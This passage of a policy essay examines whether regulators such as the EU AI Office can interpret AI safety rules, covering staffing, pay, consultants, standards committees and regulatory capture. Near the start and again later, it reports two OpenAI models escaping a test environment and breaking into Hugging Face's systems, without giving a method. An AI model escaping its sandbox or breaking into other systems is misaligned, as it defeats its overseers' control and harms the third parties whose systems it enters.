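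Judging a company's answers takes more skill than sending it questions. In July, for example, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If a regulator had asked a month earlier whether the environment was secure, OpenAI might honestly have answered yes. A specialist would then have asked which outside software the environment relied on and what would happen if that software had a flaw.

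The Office can also rely on complaints to find problems. The Czech site AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints while the team is this small. Relying on complaints worked badly in New York because job applicants couldn't see the software. The AI Office has a better chance because it has set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers and can see what happens inside. But it still needs staff who understand a test well enough to assess a whistleblower's report that it was badly run.

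### How many people the work needs

Whether 36 people are too few depends on how many models they have to check and how thoroughly. If the EU Code's safety chapter applies to 5 to 15 companies, as its chairs expected, the unit has between two and seven people for each. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares the Office with METR, which has about 30 staff and concentrates on one kind of risk, models that act on their own. The Office looks small by comparison, although METR's staff also spend time inventing many of their tests, while the Office can start from the reports that companies send it.

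A rough calculation shows how much depends on thoroughness. Suppose that ten companies each release three models a year, and that the AI Office repeats the companies' tests on all 30. If each of the four risks in the Code needs four testers for the usual minimum of 20 business days, each model needs 16 testers for four weeks:

30 models × 16 testers × 4 weeks = 1,920 weeks of work

1,920 weeks / 44 working weeks a year ≈ 44 testers

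That is more than the whole unit, which also has managers and other duties. If the Office instead repeated the tests for only one risk in each model, the work would fall to 480 weeks and require about 11 testers. The numbers of models and testers are invented, but they show why well-informed people could disagree about whether the 36 staff are enough.

Advocates of stricter enforcement have proposed several staffing targets. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by the same year, so the two figures are probably not independent estimates. The experts who led the drafting of the Code proposed 100 people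 for the AI Safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the Act. If the Commission fills all the posts it expects in 2027, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people.

The new staff will also have new work, so some of their time will not go to reading reports about weapons tests. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement and partly to run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, the Office supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, such as a shopping site's chatbot.

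Most people who publish these figures want to prove something with them. Think tanks that work on AI safety want more enforcement, and an agency that hopes for a bigger budget has a reason to report a shortage. Virkkunen had a reason to make staffing look adequate when she gave the figure of over 40, because the member of parliament had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules at all after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Her figure is still close to Stan's, which makes the size of the unit one of the more reliable numbers in this debate.

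### What the jobs pay

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay, in US dollars, for technical jobs at public bodies, at METR and at the European offices of four leading AI companies.

| Employer | Base pay | Where the figures come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office, Brussels | $52,000–109,000 | Official EU salary grades |
| UK AI Security Institute, London | $126,000–175,000 | Civil service pay bands and the institute's careers site |
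| METR, United States | $200,000–340,000 | Salaries METR offers for roles such as research engineer |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 | Salary reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi |

Even the best-paid specialist at the AI Office earns less than half of the lowest company figure. The real gap is probably larger because the table leaves out the shares that AI companies give their staff. Technical workers at the top companies can easily earn packages worth more than a million dollars a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025). But EU officials pay very little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than in the table. The company figures are less reliable than the official ones because they depend on who chooses to report a salary.

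The AI Office pays lawyers and policy specialists on the same scale as its engineers, $52,000 to $109,000, while the UK institute pays $49,000 to $74,000 for policy roles and $58,000 to $101,000 for legal ones. AI companies pay both groups far more, about $199,000 to $290,000. So the UK institute's pay advantage over the AI Office is in technical jobs, where it pays well above the usual civil service rates. A regulator with a rigid pay scale may find it easier to hire lawyers who can interpret "state of the art" than technical staff who can judge whether a particular test meets that standard.

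### How the UK institute hired

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can attract these specialists. Founded in 2023, it had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its hires include Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. The institute's top technical salary is only about three quarters of the lowest company figure in the table, so a government evidently doesn't have to match company pay to hire good people.

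Pay was only one of the institute's advantages. According to Transformer, it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, while the AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance their nationalities. The institute's founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government", as its chair, Ian Hogarth, put it. It also began with £100 million, about two and a half times the AI Office's €46.5 million. Because the institute had all these advantages, its success can't show which mattered most, or how well the AI Office would do if it changed only its pay.

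The Office takes several months to hire, and some applicants took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds Transformer's publisher. Applications to become the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce until July 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems. The AI Safety unit also had no head in September 2025, more than a year after the Office opened.

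Better rules might not be enough, however. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI policy at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few AI specialists have European nationality. Many of those in demand move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Public bodies also recruit from one another, so one gains staff that another loses. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the UK institute for the AI Office, and at least two people moved the other way in 2025.

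The British example also calls for caution because the institute is not a regulator, and a researcher who enjoys trying to make an advanced model misbehave may not enjoy checking compliance reports. Voss wrote in 2024 that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, comparing the institute's 150 staff with the 30 people in Brussels implementing the Act. The institute was less than twice as large as the whole AI Office. Neither ratio is quite fair, since the institute had no law to enforce and the Office had many duties besides enforcement.

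The earlier argument for scarcity did not settle whether regulators lack money or the skills are rare. The British example suggests that more people would work for governments than the AI Office has hired, and that some of the shortage in Brussels comes from pay and nationality rules that the EU could change. Pal's point suggests that supply would still be limited if every government made the same changes.

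### National authorities in the EU

The AI Office is only one of the bodies that enforce the Act. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, the Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight countries on it in March 2026.

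A government can name a contact point without employing any AI specialists, so the missing entries are better evidence of slow administration than of scarce skills. They still matter, because a country can hardly start recruiting for the responsible agency before deciding which agency that is.

Germany planned 100 full-time posts for its national body in a 2025 draft law, more than the AI Office's two enforcement units had then or have now. The German staff would also have many other duties, including running a sandbox and a help desk for companies. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Brussels and the member states are competing for the same specialists. If several large countries made similar plans, together they would need hundreds of people, though not all of them would have to understand advanced models.

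How many qualified people regulators need will depend partly on how often the law is unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the Act's risk categories and could not clearly classify nearly 40% of them. An authority will need more staff if it has to investigate four cases in ten just to find out which rules apply.

The EU has given these authorities more time by postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But they have had to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They can ask for help from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who also advise the AI Office. The panel is nearly as large as the AI Office's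 two enforcement units, which have 71 people in total, but its members are part-time advisers rather than staff.

### Countries with AI strategies and no regulator

Outside the richest countries, the regulator may not exist yet. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) cites the AGILE Index 2025, which compares AI governance in 40 countries. High-income countries score more than 40 percentage points higher than middle-income ones on their ability to implement regulation. This gap is in index points rather than numbers of specialists, so the paper's examples are more informative.

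Bangladesh's national AI policy of early 2026 proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect one of those bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division. Most would have no background in machine learning. This is a forecast, but Chowdhury and Das know how new agencies in Bangladesh usually start.

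Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026. The Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy still did not exist when Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026. Rwanda approved an AI policy in April 2023 that would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years. By the end of 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2% of the total, and its Responsible AI Office had not opened by April 2026 either.

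Chowdhury and Das call the gap structural rather than a matter of political will. The examples don't quite prove that, since a government that leaves an office unopened for years may have other priorities. They do show that a shortage of interpreters is not always the main constraint. Rwanda would first need money for an office, and Ghana would need to set one up, before either could try to recruit people who can judge an impact assessment. In Bangladesh the order may be reversed, because the officials would be there from the start but would need to be taught machine learning.

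### Why headcount is a poor measure

Headcounts are popular because they are easy to compare, but they leave out most of what interpretive capacity means. Virkkunen's answer about technical backgrounds is an example. A cybersecurity specialist may be excellent at judging a hacking test but unable to tell whether a test about making a biological virus is realistic. A unit with forty such specialists could be strong on one of the Code's four risks and weak on another.

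A headcount also doesn't measure experience. Lawfare compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger, and its members had already spent years enforcing competition law. A newly hired engineer may understand a model better than any of them but not know how to write a decision that would survive a company's legal challenge.

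Other measures would reveal more, though each has its own blind spot:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of staff | How much a government is willing to spend | What the staff can do |
| Staff by subject | Risks that nobody in the agency can assess | How good the specialists are |
| Time to fill a post | Whether money and hiring rules attract candidates | Whether the agency advertised the right post |
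| Staff turnover | Whether trained people stay | Why they leave |
| Follow-up questions on company reports | Whether anyone reads the reports closely | Problems that the company left out |
| Errors found in a deliberately flawed report | Whether staff can judge technical evidence | Mistakes that the report's writer didn't think of |

The last of these would measure interpretive capacity most directly. A regulator could take a real test report, ask an outside specialist to hide five serious faults in it, and give it to several of its own staff. Finding four or five of the faults would be good evidence that the staff are skilled in that subject. If they found only one, hiring more people with the same background might not help much. The regulator might be reluctant to publish a bad result, but it would learn which specialists to hire next.

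Some of the AI Office's difficulties would remain even with a much larger staff. Testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the Office will get it, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers. The law also has gaps. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the July break-in at Hugging Face fell into a legal grey area because the Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model. An expert at the AI Office might therefore understand exactly how the models got out and still be unable to show that OpenAI had broken the law.

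Staffing figures and salaries therefore can't show how much extra staff would improve enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Office is "likely understaffed". That seems reasonable given how much the office has to do, but they infer it from the size of the task, the pay and comparisons with other bodies. In New York, the state's auditors found more than the city's agency because they looked more carefully.

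The AI Office's expansion could provide better evidence if its two enforcement units grow by more than half in 2027 while its legal powers stay the same. A before-and-after comparison would have to leave out the Office's new duties and allow for the months new staff spend learning the job. It would also require the Commission to publish enough about its cases for outsiders to count them.

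## Consultants as interpreters of the rules

An organisation that can't hire enough people to interpret a rule can pay a consultant to do it. Consultants can usually start within weeks and bring skills that the client lacks. For example, when the British government was writing AI Govern, a guide for firms that use AI, it bought outside expertise for the part on measuring and reducing a system's risks, according to a contract notice on Find a Tender (2025).

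A consultant can also share the blame. If a regulator rejects a company's reading of a rule, the directors can point out that they paid for outside advice. Few clients would admit to hiring a consultant for this reason, so it is hard to know how many do.

Consultants can change what a rule means in practice. They may help draft it, or sell one reading of it to so many clients that the reading becomes standard. A client that relies on consultants for years may never develop the skills to question their advice.

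### Who wrote the EU Code of Practice

In 2024 the AI Office had nine months to produce the Code of Practice, the voluntary text that spells out the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. The Office was new and still hiring. That July, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that external consultants would manage the drafting.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) reserved the job of writing the Code for academics and other independent experts, not consultants. These experts would serve as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs, and had to declare their interests and have no financial or other stake that could affect their impartiality. The Office appointed thirteen, who led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks, and companies' internal governance.

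Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. Participants could comment on each draft at meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs used the comments to write the next one. The second draft came out on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission received the final version on 10 July and, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), credited it to the 13 experts.

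The Office gave the support contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

| Who | Role in the drafting | What they could decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs | Wrote each draft | The wording |
| Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS | Organised the process and condensed comments | What went into a summary |
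| AI Office | Appointed the experts and ran the process | Who could take part and, with the member states' board, whether the Code was adequate |
| Companies that make the models | Commented, and met the chairs separately | Whether to sign |
| Everyone else | Commented | Nothing directly |

The way contractors condense comments can affect a draft. Suppose forty charities write that a company should always have to test its model for discrimination. The contractors might summarize this as "several participants asked for clearer risk categories". That would be true, but a chair who read only the summary would not learn what the charities wanted. Whether anything like this happened is unknown. The chairs could also read the original comments, and comparing them with the summaries would show what the contractors left out.

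The experts' wording carried extra weight because the Commission did not think it could edit the Code. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires companies to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, while the Code seemed to exempt them in some circumstances. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman ended the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The duty in the Act still applies, but a company that follows the Code may see little reason to collect the missing figures.

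### How much access the AI companies had

The AI companies had more contact with the chairs than other participants did. They attended the general meetings, and the Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the workshops by saying that the Code was for these companies. It promised all participants high-level minutes.

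In April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed that this access had helped the companies weaken the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It counts 15 American companies, nearly half the total, on a reported list of those invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the general meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote on them, and they could not unmute themselves. The groups' sources also said the Office never distributed the promised minutes. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft.

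Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied the charge, Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. He said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for AI companies only. A better defence would be that the drafters needed the workshops because the companies know which tests are feasible and what they cost.

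The campaigners' most specific evidence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that every company must assess to an optional list, and the third draft did so. That draft also softened the rules on copyright. The second draft would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they got from others. The third replaced this with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data.

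These changes are consistent with the claim that lobbying worked, but the chairs may have had other reasons. They might have doubted, for example, that the Act allowed such a broad list of compulsory risks. The softer wording also gives interpreters more to do, because someone now has to decide which efforts are reasonable.

Benifei and other members of parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained, in a March 2025 letter to Virkkunen, that the drafts were watering it down, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). A week later the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process over what it called the "exorbitant weight of industry", Eunews reported.

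In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged that the Commission later gave leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year. They explained that the companies had so much influence because some officials measured the Code's success by how many big companies signed it, so a company could ask for changes by threatening not to sign. But Meta, which called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, never signed, although the third draft was weaker.

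### The complaint about the contractors

The companies could have done all this without consultants. In a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025, the campaign groups argued that the contractors had commercial interests in the rules they were helping to prepare.

According to the groups, Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. It gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when the firm was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

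An earlier report had said that none of Wavestone's clients made general-purpose models. That could be true even if the groups are right, because a firm can help other companies install Microsoft's software, and earn more if that software sells well, without working for Microsoft.

Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that the Commission's tender ruled out bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work. It is debatable whether the contractors' ties to companies count as such interests. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that ties to a company don't automatically create a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic for democracy. He also wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether anyone had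 checked.

The Commission doesn't seem to have answered that question publicly. It did not reply to the groups before they published their April report, and it had not answered their follow-up questions by June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. Insiders told the groups that the contractors managed contacts with participants, handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. The Ombudsman doesn't appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

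Earlier cases suggest that the Ombudsman might look for conflicts of interest and the appearance of bias. In 2020 the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for hiring the asset manager BlackRock to study how banking supervisors should take account of environmental and social factors, saying it should have been "more vigilant" in checking for a conflict of interest (Agence Europe, *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*). In 2023 the Commission cancelled a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased (European Ombudsman, 2023).

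In both cases the contractor was going to write the study itself. The Code's contractors had a smaller role. The campaigners have shown that these contractors had commercial ties, but not that they changed any of the Code's text. The identical lobbying papers, which came from the AI companies, are much better evidence of influence.

### How employers' readings reached the courts

Interpreters can shape a law without drafting it, as happened with American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little detail on how to comply. Personnel managers and employment lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures.

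The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that much of this was symbolic compliance, meaning policies, forms and reports that show attention to a rule without changing the conduct it governs. She also argued that judges came to accept it as actual compliance. If she is right, compliance professionals helped decide what the law required of their own employers.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges merely mentioning an employer's compliance structures, treating them as relevant, and deferring to them. A judge who deferred took the existence of a complaint procedure, for example, as a sign that the employer was fair, without asking whether the procedure worked.

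Judges deferred more often over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives. In 1998 the Supreme Court made such procedures part of a defence. An employer could avoid liability for some harassment by a supervisor if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

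The study is limited evidence about consultants. Many of the people who built these structures were employees of the companies, and written opinions leave out the many disputes that settled. Some procedures may also have improved over those 35 years, in which case some of the added deference was deserved.

Still, the conditions that encouraged deference are likely to arise in AI cases. A judge can't see whether a model was safe on the day of its release, but can see that the company had a safety policy, a committee and a consultant's report. Texas law protects companies that substantially comply with NIST's guide, and a judge applying it could accept these as compliance or ask what the committee did when a test went badly. The early cases will matter a great deal because lawyers will advise other companies to copy whatever the judges accepted.

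### One reading sold to many clients

Privacy law is a closer parallel, because outside firms do more of the interpreting. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman described companies passing their legal duties to in-house privacy teams, then to lawyers, and finally to vendors that sell compliance software. The vendors' engineers had to decide what the law meant to write the software, and Waldman found that they often built in a narrow reading.

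The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows how this can happen. It requires companies to keep records of how they use personal data, which software does well. It also requires them to design products that protect privacy. This is harder to automate because someone has to ask whether a product needs the data at all. A vendor that sells a record-keeping tool as "GDPR compliance" has left out the harder duty, and a customer without a privacy specialist may not notice.

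Waldman's evidence is mostly qualitative. It shows how a product can narrow a law, but not what share of products do so or whether customers would have done better without one. A small company with no software might have kept no records.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of companies sharing one interpretation. Suppose 50 companies each interpret a new AI rule for themselves, and each has a 10% chance of missing an important duty. On average five will miss it, and a regulator that compares companies will see that those five are unusual. Now suppose all 50 buy their interpretation from one consultancy, which also has a 10% chance of missing the duty. The average is still five, but now there is a 90% chance that no company misses it and a 10% chance that all 50 do. If all 50 miss it, the mistake would look like normal practice, and a regulator that objected would have to challenge the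 whole industry.

A shared reading can also be better than 50 separate ones, because the consultancy can spend more on its interpretation when 50 clients are paying for it. If this reduced the chance of a mistake to 2%, the average number of companies with a mistaken reading would fall from five to one. This improvement depends on clients rewarding a careful reading, and many would probably prefer a cheap one that lets them do little.

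Firms that sell interpretations of rules have good reason to take part in the drafting process, because participants hear which readings the drafters rejected and clients will pay for that knowledge. In *Anne-Gabrielle Haie Appointed to European Commission's Expert Group* (2024), the law firm Steptoe announced that one of its partners, who advises clients on digital rules, had joined the expert group "in charge of drafting" the EU Code. She was not one of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, and it is not improper for a lawyer to take part in an open consultation.

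### Hospitals that spent more on consultants

If consultants taught their clients to do better, organisations that hired more of them should improve. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in 120 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England. It compared each trust's spending on management consultants with its efficiency over four years. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on consultants.

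Higher spending on consultants went with lower efficiency overall, although some trusts may have benefited. Hospitals in trouble are more likely to call in consultants, which could explain this pattern. The researchers used statistical methods to reduce this bias, but they could not rule it out because consultants were not assigned to hospitals at random. A reorganisation might also disrupt a hospital for a year or two before it saves any money, and four years may be too short to see the benefit.

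*The management consultancy effect* (2022), a later paper by the same group, found that hospital trusts' use of consultants tended to create demand for more consulting. This could be because the trusts never learn to do the work themselves, or because they have problems that last for years.

These consultants mostly advised on management and costs, so the findings offer little direct evidence about interpreting AI rules. They do weaken the assumption that clients gain consultants' skills just by working with them. A regulator that wants its staff to learn from a consultant would probably have to write that into the contract and check afterwards what the staff can do.

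### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the review, and part of Deloitte's task was to check whether the system's rules matched the law behind them.

Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book that did not exist. He found about 20 errors, including references to imaginary research and an invented quotation from a court judgment. After the press reported them, Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an AI language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

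The department may be right about the recommendations. The report found that officials could not properly trace the system's rules back to the legislation, and that could be true even if some footnotes were false. But a reader who finds an invented court quotation in a report about legal compliance has reason to wonder how carefully its writers checked the rest.

The department apparently published the report without noticing any of these errors, though finding them didn't require rare skills. Anyone with a library catalogue could have discovered that the book didn't exist, and a government lawyer could have looked up the judgment in a few minutes. Probably nobody checked, perhaps because the department was paying Deloitte so that its own staff wouldn't have to do the work. The refund also depended on luck, since Rudge happened to know the field well enough to find the title suspicious.

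A faulty test of an AI model would be much harder to spot than an error that can be checked in a library catalogue. The client would need someone who could read the logs to find a broken scoring program.

### When consultants are useful

Consultants can fairly reply that these cases leave out ordinary work that goes well. A consultant who has helped ten companies write test procedures has seen which procedures engineers followed and which they ignored. The eleventh company gets that experience in a few weeks, when acquiring it alone might have taken years. A small company or a town council may have no other affordable way to get it.

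Consultants are also useful when the work comes in short bursts. The AI Office needed people to organise meetings and sort comments from hundreds of organisations, but only until the Code was finished. Permanent staff would have taken months to hire and would have needed other work afterwards. The companies that received the Office's first requests for information in August 2026 were in a similar position. A company that gets one such request a year can reasonably hire outside lawyers to help with it.

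A client's ability to judge a consultant's work matters more than whether it hires one. If the client has enough interactional expertise to question the consultant, it can refuse to pay until the answers are clear. Otherwise, it can only accept or reject the consultant's conclusion as a whole.

The AI Office will need such people for its own contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for technical work worth €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Five of the six contracts deal with types of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Those contractors will build tests and write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessment. The sixth contract covers software for running evaluations.

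This work could influence the rules more than organising the Code's meetings did. Companies tend to collect the evidence a form requires, so if a template has no space for failed tests, companies may never report them. A good template would save the Office's staff a lot of time, and good tests would let them check companies' results for themselves. Before relying on either, the staff could run the tests on a model with a known dangerous ability to see whether they detect it.

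## Capture when AI companies supply or pay the interpreters

A consultant paid by AI companies may still give a regulator honest advice, and an AI company's engineer may write an excellent test. Their ties are a reason to check their work more carefully, but they don't show that it is flawed. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. It means an industry uses its influence to steadily shift rules, or how officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own.

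AI companies can influence how people interpret safety rules because they supply many of the people who write technical standards and usually choose and pay their own auditors.

### Rewards, information and outlook

The economist George Stigler described capture as a kind of trade in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although he didn't use the word "capture". An industry offers politicians votes and money in return for government favours, such as protection from new competitors. He was writing about politicians more than technical staff, but a specialist at a regulator who hopes for a job at an AI company has a similar incentive.

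Companies can also get their way by overwhelming an agency with technical material, as the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued of American agencies in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Suppose a company sends 3,000 pages of comments on a proposed test, in terms that few outsiders understand. The agency has to deal with all of it or risk losing in court, and a charity with two staff gives up. This can happen even if every comment is true. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) cites a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did.

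James Kwak described a third form of capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators may adopt an industry's outlook without any reward, because people are more easily persuaded by those they identify with, look up to or know socially. An AI specialist at a regulator may admire the research of the people she supervises and may have studied with them. If they consider a risk acceptable, she may agree because she respects them. Such influence is hard to prove, because she would sincerely believe the risk was acceptable, and she might be right.

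### Telling capture from presence

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people allege capture too readily. They want anyone who alleges it to show what the public interest was, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately acted to cause the move and plausibly caused a good part of it.

Suppose a committee's draft standard requires companies to test every new version of a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The companies object, and the final standard requires tests only for "major" versions. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that testing every version was better for the public even after counting the cost, and that the companies' objections caused the change. If a university researcher had produced good evidence that minor versions never differ in their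 ability to help with cyberattacks, the charge of capture would be weak, even though every company liked the result.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. A weakly captured committee is therefore worth repairing.

This test for capture is hard to meet because companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public interest, and a regulator who has absorbed an industry's outlook leaves no record of having done so. Failing to prove capture is therefore only modest evidence that none occurred. For instance, no outsider knows why the drafters of the EU Code granted identical requests from Google and Microsoft.

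### Counting the members of JTC 21

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set it up in June 2021. The Act requires companies, for example, to reduce certain risks to an "acceptable" level, and the standards are supposed to help them work out what this means. Companies that follow the harmonised standards will be legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, so most will probably adopt the committee's interpretation.

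CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee, then adding others whom colleagues had named in posts or whose online profiles mentioned it.

| Background | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
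| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The campaigners add the first two rows and conclude that 55% of the members represent corporate interests. They include consultants in that figure because consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

The campaigners' list is incomplete and relies mostly on what people wrote about themselves. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the campaigners missed 57. Companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of those 57 worked for them, and 68% if all did.

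The European Commission has also described the committee's membership in two different ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That claim was based on a questionnaire that a task group of the committee had launched in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't access.

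Both counts could be roughly right. Consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, and counting the 24 consultants in the campaigners' table as independent would reduce the companies' share to 38%. The membership may also have changed, and the Commission did not say how many experts had answered.

Headcounts also don't show who does the work. An officer on one country's AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. Large companies can join the national standards bodies of several countries, and those bodies hold the votes on JTC 21. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders have to present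 the position agreed in their country.

Consumer groups and trade unions do have some support. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, which has to cover all their standards work. A group representing small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, but none of these organisations can vote.

The companies have a strong presence on the committee and many opportunities to influence it. Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that a standard had changed for the worse before calling this capture.

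### A dispute about the word "risk"

The best-documented possible case of capture involves ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the equivalent international committee described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also JTC 21's editor for this item.

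In the AI Act, "risk" means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation. Suppose a company finds that its software for ranking CVs is unfair to older applicants. If it considered only the risk to itself, it could weigh the likely cost of lawsuits against the profit from the software and decide to change nothing, but under the Act it would have to consider the risk to the applicants.

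It is fairly easy, then, to say what the public interest was and to show that companies acted against it. The companies may simply have wanted to save money by following one standard across the many countries where they sell. Agreements between the European and international bodies also give priority to international standards that meet European needs.

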